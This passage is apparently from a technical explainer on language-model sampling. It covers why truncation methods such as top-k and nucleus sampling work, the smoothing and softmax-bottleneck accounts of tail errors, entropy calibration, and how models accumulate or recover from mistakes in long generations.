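Khanbayov and Kurban also report that Llama-3.1-8B has 2.16% of its probability outside the top 256 tokens and 0.18% outside the top 4,096. The tail probability therefore falls about twelvefold when the cutoff is 16 times larger. The idealised power law predicts the rate of decline fairly well, at about tenfold, but underestimates how much probability is in the tail, with only 0.8% outside the top 256.

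### How large the nucleus is in practice

Park and colleagues write that predictions typically concentrate in fewer than 100 tokens, whatever the model, even when the vocabulary has around 100,000. They give this as the reason for their sampler's design but don't give a table of measurements.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models, including GPT2-XL, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B, over human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news. At each position they recorded the size of the pool, the probability it held and whether it contained the token the writer had used. The averages cover all five models, not all of which have vocabularies above 100,000.

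| Cutoff | Mean pool size | Probability outside the pool | Writers' tokens outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 10 | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k 50 | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p 0.6 | 7 | 28% | 29.6% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |

The figure of fewer than 100 tokens fits the average at *p* = 0.9 but not at 0.95, where the pool is more than twice as large. It also fits some models better than others. In Gemma-3-4B, an average of 15.1% of the probability lies outside the top 64 tokens, so more than a tenth of positions must need over 64 tokens to reach 0.95. That minimum assumes that the tail holds all the probability at those positions and 5% at every other position. The real share is probably higher, since no position has all its probability in the tail.

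The last two columns of the table test the claim that tail tokens are over-represented. At every cutoff, writers chose tokens outside the pool about as often as the models' probabilities predicted, or slightly more often. So on human-written text, these five models do not put too much total probability beyond the usual cutoffs. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that such an average match does not prove the probabilities accurate, because a model can give the tail the right total probability but divide it among the wrong tokens.

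## Why the tail is less reliable than the head

There are two main explanations for why a model can assign the tail's probability to the wrong tokens. One is that training favours giving every token some probability, even those that could not come next. The other is that the network's output layer is too small to express every possible distribution.

### Smoothing: a little probability for every token

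Log loss penalizes a model far more for giving near-zero probability to a token that occurs than for giving a little probability to a token that never does, because the second error only slightly lowers the probabilities of the other tokens.

Suppose that the next token is a complete surprise 1% of the time, and that it could then be any of 50,000 tokens. If the model reserves 1% of its probability for surprises and divides it equally, each token gets 0.0000002. The log loss on a surprise is then 22 bits, and the reserve adds 0.014 bits at each step without one, for an average of 0.24 bits over all steps. Reserving only one part in a billion would nearly double the average, to 0.46 bits. The reserve that minimizes the average log loss is exactly 1%, the true rate of surprises. The model's tail then has the right total probability, although at most steps none of the tokens sharing it is a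 sensible continuation.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turned this reasoning into a simple model of a language model. They treat the next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text, $p^*$, and a smoothing distribution, $s$, that is close to uniform:

$$p(v) = \lambda\,p^*(v) + (1-\lambda)\,s(v)$$

The weight $\lambda$ can vary with the context but stays near 1, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest 0.8 as an example of its minimum. The aim of truncation is then to undo the smoothing by finding the support, the tokens for which $p^*(v)$ is above zero. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may need this smoothing because training often uses each text only once, so every update comes from text that is new to the model.

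The mixture limits how probable a token outside the support can be. For such a token $p^*(v)$ is zero, so all of its probability comes from the smoothing term. If no token's share of $s$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size and $\gamma$ is a small constant, then

$$p(v) \le \frac{(1+\gamma)(1-\lambda_{\min})}{N}$$

With $\lambda_{\min}$ = 0.8, $\gamma$ = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0000044, or about one in 230,000. Any token with a probability above that would belong to the support. Tokens outside the support could still add up to almost 20% of the probability, because there are so many of them.

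Hewitt and colleagues get a second limit by assuming that smoothing is weaker when the true distribution has high entropy. A token outside the support then has a probability of at most $\alpha e^{-H}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $H$ is the entropy, computed with natural logarithms. The term $e^{-H}$ is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy, such as 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. A token with a low probability can therefore still be acceptable at a step where every option is improbable. The two limits led to epsilon and eta sampling, which a later section covers.

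### A 5-gram model after one stray word

Smoothing is much older than neural networks. A 5-gram model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. Most possible five-word sequences have a count of zero, so developers add smoothing to avoid an infinite loss when one appears in new text.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text, and sampled from it with and without uniform smoothing. Without smoothing, the model produced locally coherent text, such as a passage about a flight controller for a quadcopter. With smoothing, a medical sentence read normally up to "a significant reduction in" but soon broke down into fragments such as "McK 400 ruled".

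The collapse begins when the decoder draws a word from outside the support. The last four words then form a sequence that is absent from the model's counts, so the next word can come only from the smoothing distribution. That word is random too and creates another unseen sequence, which leaves the model almost no way to recover.

A neural network doesn't depend on exact matches in this way. It can learn that "home" fits where "house" appeared in its training text, so it still has some basis for predicting what follows an unfamiliar sequence. The experiment shows how a single stray word can do lasting damage, but it exaggerates the effect on a modern model.

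### Does smoothing describe trained models?

Recent models sometimes produce the kind of stray token that the smoothing account predicts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes gibberish tokens in generated text, including a random Tibetan token in an otherwise coherent passage. The developers flagged rare tokens whose probability was less than about a seventh of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. At the positions where these tokens appeared, the most probable token was a coherent continuation, most often "the", and the top three tokens held a median of 70% of the probability. The developers attribute the gibberish to the combined probability of many very improbable tokens, which was high enough for the decoder to draw one.

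In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters directly with their training data, the Pile. For a given context, he counted the tokens that followed it in the Pile, then measured how far their distribution was from the model's.

In rare contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model spreads probability over many more tokens than the counts do. For example, the words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the data, so the counts put all the probability on the one token that followed. The model spreads its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens. This is sensible because many other words could have followed, and one example is too little evidence to rule them out.

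Hewitt and colleagues assume that smoothing weakens at high entropy, which they call "probably the most tenuous assumption" in their account. Their main argument is that a model has usually seen a great deal of evidence for its highest-entropy distributions, such as those after "A" or "The". But Izzo found that even among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the fit got worse as the entropy of the data rose, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model.

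One such context is a line of Java code ending in "private String", where the next token starts a variable name. It occurs 14,151 times in the data. The effective number of options is about 310 in the data and about 1,000 in the model's distribution. Making the model's distribution match the data would require moving 79% of its probability to different tokens. The context occurs too often for random variation in the counts to explain most of that gap.

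This counts against the version of the smoothing idea in which a cutoff can safely fall as entropy rises, though it doesn't refute smoothing in general. The fit also improved with longer contexts, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary use, where contexts are usually much longer. The Pythia models are much smaller than today's frontier models, and their developers initialized the two largest with incorrect values, which may have made their training worse.

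### The softmax bottleneck

Before the softmax, the network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's logit. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,600 numbers in its hidden state and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so it has only 1,600 values to adjust when setting more than 50,000 probabilities.

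This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck, although it comes from the output layer and not from the softmax function. For example, if the hidden state is a single number, $h$, and three tokens have output values of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, then their probabilities when $h$ is 2.55 are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Changing $h$ changes all three together, and no value of $h$ gives certain combinations, such as 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50.

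For a full-size model, the restriction appears in a table of log probabilities for many contexts. The table's rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build it, can't exceed the length of the hidden state plus one. If real language needs more patterns than that, the model will have some error however long it trains. In particular, the probabilities of tokens with similar output lists tend to rise and fall together.

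Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues proposed in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that truncation works partly because it removes errors of this kind. They stacked GPT-2 XL's distributions for up to 10,000 contexts into a matrix and found that its rank levelled off at 1,600, as expected. When they first applied nucleus sampling or another cutoff, the rank kept growing well past 1,600. Truncation therefore produces distributions that the output layer can't produce alone, though a higher rank doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

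### When a cutoff is guaranteed to work

Finlayson and colleagues also proved that a cutoff can remove every token whose true probability is zero, provided that the model's errors have a known limit. If the model never underestimates the natural logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, it gives every token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability.

Theorem 1 states that, under this condition, no token's probability can be too high by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. The proof uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so a token can gain only what the others lose:

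$$p(v) = 1 - \sum_{u \ne v} p(u) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}\bigl(1 - p^*(v)\bigr) \le p^*(v) + 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

A token outside the support has a true probability of zero, so the model can give it a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. It follows (Corollary 1) that a decoder that keeps only tokens with probabilities above a cutoff of at least $1 - e^{-\delta}$ discards every token outside the support.

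| δ | Smallest fraction of its true probability that any token receives | Cutoff required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.095 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.50 |

These cutoffs are very high. When Finlayson and colleagues tuned a fixed minimum probability for the four GPT-2 models, the best values were 0.0003 and 0.0009. The theorem guarantees a cutoff of 0.0009 only if the model underestimates no token in the vocabulary by more than 0.09%. At δ = 0.1, which is less strict but still demanding, the cutoff of 0.095 would allow at most ten tokens at any step. It would allow none after "My name is", because GPT-2's most probable continuation, "David", has a probability of only 0.011.

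We can choose a value of δ without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. The true probability can't exceed 1, so the model's smallest predicted probability limits how far it can underestimate anything. This δ requires a cutoff of 1 minus that smallest probability, which is too close to 1 to be useful in practice.

For nucleus sampling, the guarantee varies from step to step with the probability of the least probable token kept. In the PEAKED example, the nucleus at *p* = 0.95 contains only one token, which has probability 0.96. The theorem guarantees that this token is in the support as long as δ is below 3.2, which allows the model to underestimate other tokens 25-fold. In FLAT, the same setting keeps tokens with a probability of 0.00098, and the guarantee fails once δ reaches about 0.001. The theorem gives a reason to discard improbable tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the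 usual settings keep only tokens in the support.

The guarantee requires such a high cutoff because it covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability lands on one token. The condition on δ is the same mixture formula that Hewitt and colleagues use, with $\lambda = e^{-\delta}$, except that the smoothing distribution can have any shape. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the safe cutoff is 0.2 for an arbitrary smoothing distribution and 0.0000044 for the nearly uniform one in the earlier example. The assumption about where misplaced probability goes changes the cutoff by a factor of about 45,000.

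### Keeping a rarer token and rejecting a likelier one

The true pattern of errors probably lies between those extremes. After the single word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43 and the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022. Finlayson and colleagues consider "Sw" a questionable continuation and suggest it gets that probability because its output list resembles that of "Swift". If "Sw" is an error, its probability is about 500 times what the nearly uniform smoothing in the example would allow.

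"Sw" also ranks above "Hanson", a plausible surname with a probability of 0.0017. No probability threshold can remove "Sw" and keep "Hanson". No choice of *k* or *p* can either, because top-k and nucleus sampling also keep tokens from the top of the ranking down.

The basis-aware method of Finlayson and colleagues tries to get around this by using the output layer itself. If training has found the hidden state with the lowest possible log loss for a context, then the average of the tokens' output lists, weighted by probability, is the same under the model's distribution as under the true one. In their notation, with $W$ for the table of output lists, this is

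$$W^{\top} p^* = W^{\top} p$$

This gives one equation for each number in the hidden state. The true distribution is unknown but must satisfy all of them. To test a token, the method looks for a distribution that satisfies the equations and gives that token zero probability. If none exists, the token must be in the support. The practical version adds the earlier condition on δ, draws a token from the full distribution, and redraws if the test fails to prove that the token is in the support.

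The three-token example shows how this can reverse the ranking. The weighted average of the output values is about 0.585, and δ is set so that no true probability can exceed 1.9 times the predicted one.

- Token 1, predicted at 0.33, could have a true probability of zero. The distribution 0, 0.70, 0.30 gives nearly the same average and stays within the limits, so the method rejects the token.
- Token 2, predicted at 0.50, must be in the support. Without it, the average could not exceed 0.55.
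- Token 3, predicted at 0.17, must be in the support too. Without it, token 1 would need a probability of 0.78 to give the right average, but its limit is 0.63.

The method therefore keeps a token at 17% and rejects one at 33%. The results for "Taylor" are more mixed. The table compares eta sampling with its basis-aware version.

| Token after "Taylor" | Model's probability | Eta sampling | Basis-aware eta |
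|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 0.43 | keeps | keeps |
| Sw | 0.0022 | keeps | rejects |
| will | 0.0019 | keeps | keeps |
| Hanson | 0.0017 | rejects | keeps |
| Lee | 0.0012 | rejects | rejects |
| Kits | 0.0011 | rejects | keeps |

The basis-aware version correctly recovers "Hanson", but it also rejects the common surname "Lee" and keeps the odder "Kits". After a prompt asking for the capital of Ghana, it keeps "Kum", presumably the start of Kumasi, another Ghanaian city, while ordinary eta and nucleus sampling keep only the start of "Accra". People may sometimes write the wrong city there, so a token can be in the support of human text without being a correct answer.

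### What the pilot found

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on the four GPT-2 models with 5,000 prompts, each the first 35 tokens of a web document. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings so that each pair of methods rejected the same share of tokens in human text.

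No method consistently scored highest across the four model sizes at the best settings for the ordinary rules. But basis-aware eta sampling scored higher at all four sizes at a stricter setting, closer to greedy decoding.

| MAUVE score, stricter setting | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eta sampling | 85.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Basis-aware eta | 87.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

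Human readers saw less of a difference. At a mild setting, they preferred the basis-aware text in 43% of pairs and the ordinary text in 38%. At a strict setting, the split was 48% to 47%. A basis-aware version of nucleus sampling did significantly worse than the others in early tests, so the pilot does not directly improve nucleus sampling, the rule most systems use.

Computation time is another obstacle. Only one of the solvers the researchers tried could handle the full set of equations in under a minute per check, which was still too slow for generating text at scale. Reducing the set to about 20 equations cut the time to about a second per check. This averaged 0.1 seconds per generated token, because most tokens are probable enough to accept without a check. For GPT-2 XL, MAUVE scores rose as the researchers added equations back. This is their best evidence that the bottleneck causes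 some of the errors, but it is indirect and comes from one model that is small by current standards.

### How much the bottleneck explains

The softmax bottleneck limits the whole distribution but may do little harm to its most probable tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved that even an output layer with random values can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. They therefore doubt that the bottleneck seriously limits language models. For truncation, the result suggests that a model can trade accuracy in the tail for accuracy in the head.

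Izzo tested whether the rank limit explains the mismatch between the Pythia models and their data. He fitted an output layer of rank 2,560, the same as in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, to the distributions counted from the Pile for about 84,000 contexts, letting the hidden states take any values. The result matched the data much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, even the largest. On this sample, the models therefore smooth the data more than the rank limit requires. However, 84,000 contexts may be easier to fit than the roughly 300 billion predictions involved in training.

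The output layer may still contribute by making training harder. During training, log loss produces a correction for every logit, but these tens of thousands of numbers have to pass back through the output layer to a hidden state with only a few thousand. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Lost in Backpropagation* that 95–99% of the correction, measured by its overall size, was lost on the way in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The remaining correction put relatively more weight on improbable tokens, where it looked like noise.

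Godey and Artzi measured the effect of the output-layer bottleneck by training eight models with the same main network but output layers of different ranks. The rank-4,096 model needed only a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss of the rank-32 model. They also invented a language in which each text repeats one symbol. In theory, the network could represent this language perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, it failed to learn the pattern at any learning rate they tried. These experiments show that the bottleneck slows learning, but they did not test whether the noise in the corrections makes the final tail probabilities less accurate.

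Their results and Izzo's also weaken a premise of the basis-aware method. Its equations are exact only when training has found the best hidden state for each context, and trained models appear to fall well short of that.

### What counts as outside the support

Both explanations refer to a true distribution of language, which nobody can observe. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is not entirely clear and use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. That text includes typing errors, quotations of nonsense and pages in the wrong language. Finlayson and colleagues give "ate" after "I went to the" as an example of a token with a true probability of zero, but a grammar book could print those words as a mistake to correct.

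If almost any token can follow almost any text with some tiny probability, a cutoff that kept every token with nonzero probability would remove almost nothing. In practice, a cutoff has to separate acceptable tokens from unacceptable ones, and which tokens are acceptable depends on the purpose of the text as well as on how often people write them.

Byte-pair encoding always applies its merges in the same order, so some pairs of tokens never appear side by side in encoded text. If the first merge joins n and e, for instance, the separate token "n" is never followed by the separate token "e". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that ruling out such impossible tokens lowered log loss by 0.00029 nats per byte for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and by 0.00021 for the 7-billion-parameter one. At about four bytes per token, impossible tokens held roughly 0.12%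 and 0.08% of the probability, so sampling from the full distribution would draw one about every 860 and 1,200 steps. These are probably among the easiest tokens for a model to rule out, because the encoding rule has no exceptions in the training data.

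## What happens after an unlikely token is sampled

A small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long text. If every step has the same probability ε of producing an unacceptable token, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such token in *n* steps is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At ε = 0.001, the risk is 18% over 200 tokens, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.9% over 10,000. That ε is plausible for full sampling, since the tokens that byte-pair encoding makes impossible held about 0.1% of the probability in two OLMo2 models. Limiting the risk to 10% over 10,000 tokens would require an ε of about one in 95,000.

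The formula underlies a familiar argument that models writing one token at a time must fail at long texts. The argument assumes that the error rate is constant and doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions, following a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds the second assumption into its mathematics by measuring the distance between a generated text and a correct one in a way that can never shrink as the texts get longer.

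Both assumptions could be wrong. A bad token does more damage than the formula implies if it makes other bad tokens more likely, but it may do no damage if the model recovers.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors matter only at a few decisive tokens. If 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 are decisive, a per-token error probability ε of 0.001 gives a 2% chance of failure instead of 63%. The objection applies better to wrong decisions than to stray tokens from the tail, which can be out of place anywhere in the text.

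### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured how errors accumulate without having to label any token as an error. They compared a model's entropy over text it generates with its log loss on text that people wrote. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$H(\hat{p}) = \mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat{p})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model and $p^*$ is the true distribution of text. The left side is the model's average surprisal on its own samples, so we can make the same comparison using the perplexities that Holtzman and colleagues reported for GPT-2 Large. Surprisal under full sampling was 0.88 bits per token higher than for human text.

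A perfect model would be calibrated, but a calibrated model can still write badly, because the averages can be equal even when some texts are dull and others incoherent. The measure still tracks quality to some extent. Cao and colleagues found that generated passages resembled human ones less when their entropy was very high or very low. Among samples from Qwen2.5-14B, passages with an entropy of about 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token read like ordinary encyclopedia text with some factual errors. A passage at 7.6 nats per token was a string of symbols and broken web code.

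During training, a language model predicts each token from human text, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier output, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

Braverman and colleagues, who defined entropy calibration in 2020, proved that if a model's distribution differs from the true one by ε (here a measure of average error, not a probability), the gap between its entropy and its log loss at step *t* is at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes from this that even a highly accurate model can become miscalibrated over a long generation. But this is a worst case, and experiments are needed to show whether real models come near it.

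### One rare token derails the text

Cao and colleagues invented a very simple language model to predict whether larger models would do better. Its training data are *m* tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the token ranked *i* has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The model stores only how often each token appears in that data.

During generation, the model samples tokens in proportion to their training counts as long as every token in the text so far appeared at least twice in training. Once it samples a token that appeared only once, it switches permanently to a "derailed" distribution, whose entropy is higher by a constant *C*.

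If *q* is the probability of drawing such a rare token at one step, the chance that the text has derailed by step *t* is the accumulation formula again. The expected entropy is therefore

$$H_t = H_0 + \bigl(1-(1-q)^t\bigr)\,C \;\approx\; H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

The approximation holds while *qt* is small, so entropy rises linearly at first. For example, if *q* is 0.001 and derailment adds 5 bits, the average is 0.9 bits too high by step 200 and 3.2 bits too high by step 1,000.

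The value of *q* is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur exactly once. For a large training set and an unlimited vocabulary, its expected value is

$$q \approx C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $C_\alpha$ depends only on α. More data lowers *q*, but how quickly depends on how heavy the tail of the language is.

| α | Exponent, 1/α − 1 | Data needed to halve *q* |
|---|---|---|
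| 1.5 | −0.33 | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 2,048 times as much |

As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and extra data hardly helps. A larger sample repeats many of the rare tokens already seen, but it also adds new ones. Real models don't treat tokens as independent draws, so Cao and colleagues have to assume that the concepts and phenomena in text follow a similarly heavy-tailed pattern. The toy model also assumes that text never recovers, which is disputed.

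### Measurements on 19 base models

They then tested 19 base models from four families, ranging from Pythia with 410 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The models continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from the Reddit collection of Fan and colleagues, and solutions to programming contest problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of the human text, plus the writing prompt or programming problem where there was one, and generated up to 1,024 more tokens.

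Log loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly over a passage. Entropy in the generated text rose with the number of steps for every model family and dataset. On prose, it rose at similar rates in small and large models, but on code it rose more slowly in the larger ones.

The next table shows how the average gap between entropy and log loss changes with model size. An exponent of −0.1 means that the gap is proportional to size raised to the power −0.1. The prediction comes from the toy model, with α estimated from the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset.

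| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With the newer families' exponents, a model ten times as large has a gap about 26% smaller on prose and 55% smaller on code. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, a 144-fold increase in size, the gap would fall by roughly half on prose, which is slow progress for such a large increase, and by more than four fifths on code.

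The match with the theory is suggestive at best. It rests on three datasets, two of which have similar values of α. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia data, because a power law over an unlimited vocabulary needs α above 1. The older and newer model families differ even on identical text, so the tail of the test data can't be the only influence. Cao and colleagues suspect that developers of the newer families finish training on cleaner and less varied data, but most of these developers don't publish the details.

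The cause of the rise in entropy is also unclear, because the experiment averaged over thousands of texts. The same curve could result from a few texts derailing suddenly or from all of them drifting slowly.

### What it costs to bring entropy down

Lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues treat log loss as a measure of diversity, because a model's log loss is low only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write. Instruction tuning, covered in a later section, usually had the same two effects.

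The temperature that closed the gap was similar for models of different sizes. Cao and colleagues suggest this is one reason people truncate about as much when sampling from large models as from small ones. The evidence for truncation is indirect, because these tests changed the temperature and not *k* or *p*. The same comparison for top-k and nucleus sampling would need a softened cutoff, as in the HUSE test, to keep log loss finite.

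Braverman and colleagues had already shown that applying temperature to whole texts can calibrate a model without raising log loss. This method raises the probability of each text to a power, then rescales over all possible texts. As *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains, ordinary low temperature favours a token that is probable now, while the whole-text version can favour a less probable token if it leads to more probable continuations.

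Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and is followed by any of ten equally likely tokens, while token B has probability 0.4 and is always followed by the same token. Ordinary temperature sampling at 0.5 squares the probabilities of A and B, which raises A's share to 69% after normalization. Squaring the probabilities of the complete pairs instead gives each of the ten pairs starting with A a weight of 0.0036 and the one pair starting with B a weight of 0.16, so A's share falls to 18%.

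The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute for any realistic length. *REWIND* (2026) describes an approximation that proposes changes to a complete response and accepts or rejects each one using a ratio of probabilities, in which the sum cancels.

Cao and colleagues took another route, adjusting one token at a time by looking ahead:

$$\tilde{p}(v) \;\propto\; p(v)^{1+a}\, e^{-a\,F(v)}$$

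$F(v)$ is the expected entropy of the rest of the text if the decoder picks token *v*, and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. A token that tends to derail the text has a high $F(v)$ and loses probability. In the two-token example, with *a* = 1, $F$ is ln 10 for A and 0 for B, and the formula again gives A a probability of 18%.

Cao and colleagues proved that this procedure can bring entropy close to log loss without raising log loss. The proof assumes that one can train accurate predictors of future entropy. The procedure works back from the last step to the first and needs a separate predictor for every step and candidate token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000. They call the procedure impractical, but their result shows that the trade-off isn't inherent in calibration. It also points to a limitation of top-k and nucleus sampling, which both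 select tokens using only their current probabilities, without accounting for the text that may follow.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested this directly. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy on individual turns still fell as it went on.

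To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Because only the earlier answers changed, this is good causal evidence that errors are not independent of one another. However, the inserted errors were wrong totals, and a random token from the tail might have a weaker or stronger effect.

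Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out reasoning before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

Other evidence of a rising error rate requires more careful interpretation. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other models repeat a fixed operation, such as shifting each letter of a string. A constant, independent error rate did not fit the results for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then dropped faster than it would with such an error rate.

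Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect later ones, but they counted an answer as wrong after its first error, so later errors could not change the score. Their curves show that longer tasks have a higher error rate even before anything has gone wrong. Length alone may explain this, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which performance fell even when the added text was only blank space. Unlikely tokens don't seem to be responsible either, because Hou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it.

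A similar problem affects the evidence from long stories. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tested ten instruction-tuned models by making them write 16,000 tokens of fiction with the option to stop turned off. The paper attributes long-text failure to small sampling errors, each of which moves the text further from what the model learned in training.

Draws from the tail are a convincing explanation for the poor text at temperature 2, when temperature is applied before the cutoff. Top-p, top-k and full sampling produced nonsense from the first passage, while a rule with a much smaller pool of tokens did not. But at temperature 1, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule, including one whose pool usually held a single token. Draws from the tail can't account for most of that decline. Forcing the model to continue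 past a natural ending probably accounts for some of it.

### When a single token decides the outcome

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens at which solutions to mathematics problems go wrong. For seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, they took one solution per problem and generated 64 new continuations from each token position. They estimated the chance of success at each position as the share of continuations that reached the right answer. A cliff token is one that lowers this chance by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for random variation.

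When factorising 1,092, for example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 where the correct factor was 3, and most continuations from that point failed. Among the same model's wrong solutions to school-level problems, restarting just before the first cliff token gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it. So one token can do lasting harm, as the toy model assumes, but the language model can often still reach the right answer.

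Most cliff tokens did not come from the tail. The table divides them into top choices to which the model gave a probability near 1, top choices with a lower probability, and lower-ranked tokens.

| Model | Top choice, nearly certain | Top choice, less certain | Lower-ranked token | Lower-ranked tokens in all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% |
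| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |

Lower-ranked tokens are 6 to 11 times as common among cliff tokens as in the text as a whole, so random draws add risk. But in Qwen3-8B, about 82% of cliff tokens were the model's top-ranked token, which no setting of *k* or *p* can remove. Ko and colleagues generated the solutions with each developer's recommended settings, which already include truncation, so the figures are weak evidence of how harmful the discarded tokens would have been.

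### Noticing and repairing an error

Of the solutions that contained a cliff token, 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell to 16%, then rose back to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Several groups have deliberately inserted mistakes to measure how often models recover from them.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some recovery in every model tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, but all except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models openly corrected the inserted error in 27% of continuations. In others, they reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so counting only open corrections understates how often an error doesn't prevent a right answer.

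Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models can recover from an error either during their reasoning or in the final answer. They began a model's reasoning with a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of school-level problems and 81.9% of harder ones. Three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 did so in under 6% of the school-level problems, but in 55–78% they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

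Models appeared to recover from their own errors much less often. When reasoning without an inserted error reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because errors that a model fixed during its reasoning don't count as wrong conclusions, and the problems that remain are the ones it finds hardest.

Models may also be worse at spotting errors in their own output than in a user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives an example in which a model corrects "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1 when the user wrote it, but not when it appears as the model's own reply. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also identifies noticing the error as the main obstacle for four open models. However, these models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the mistake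 was.

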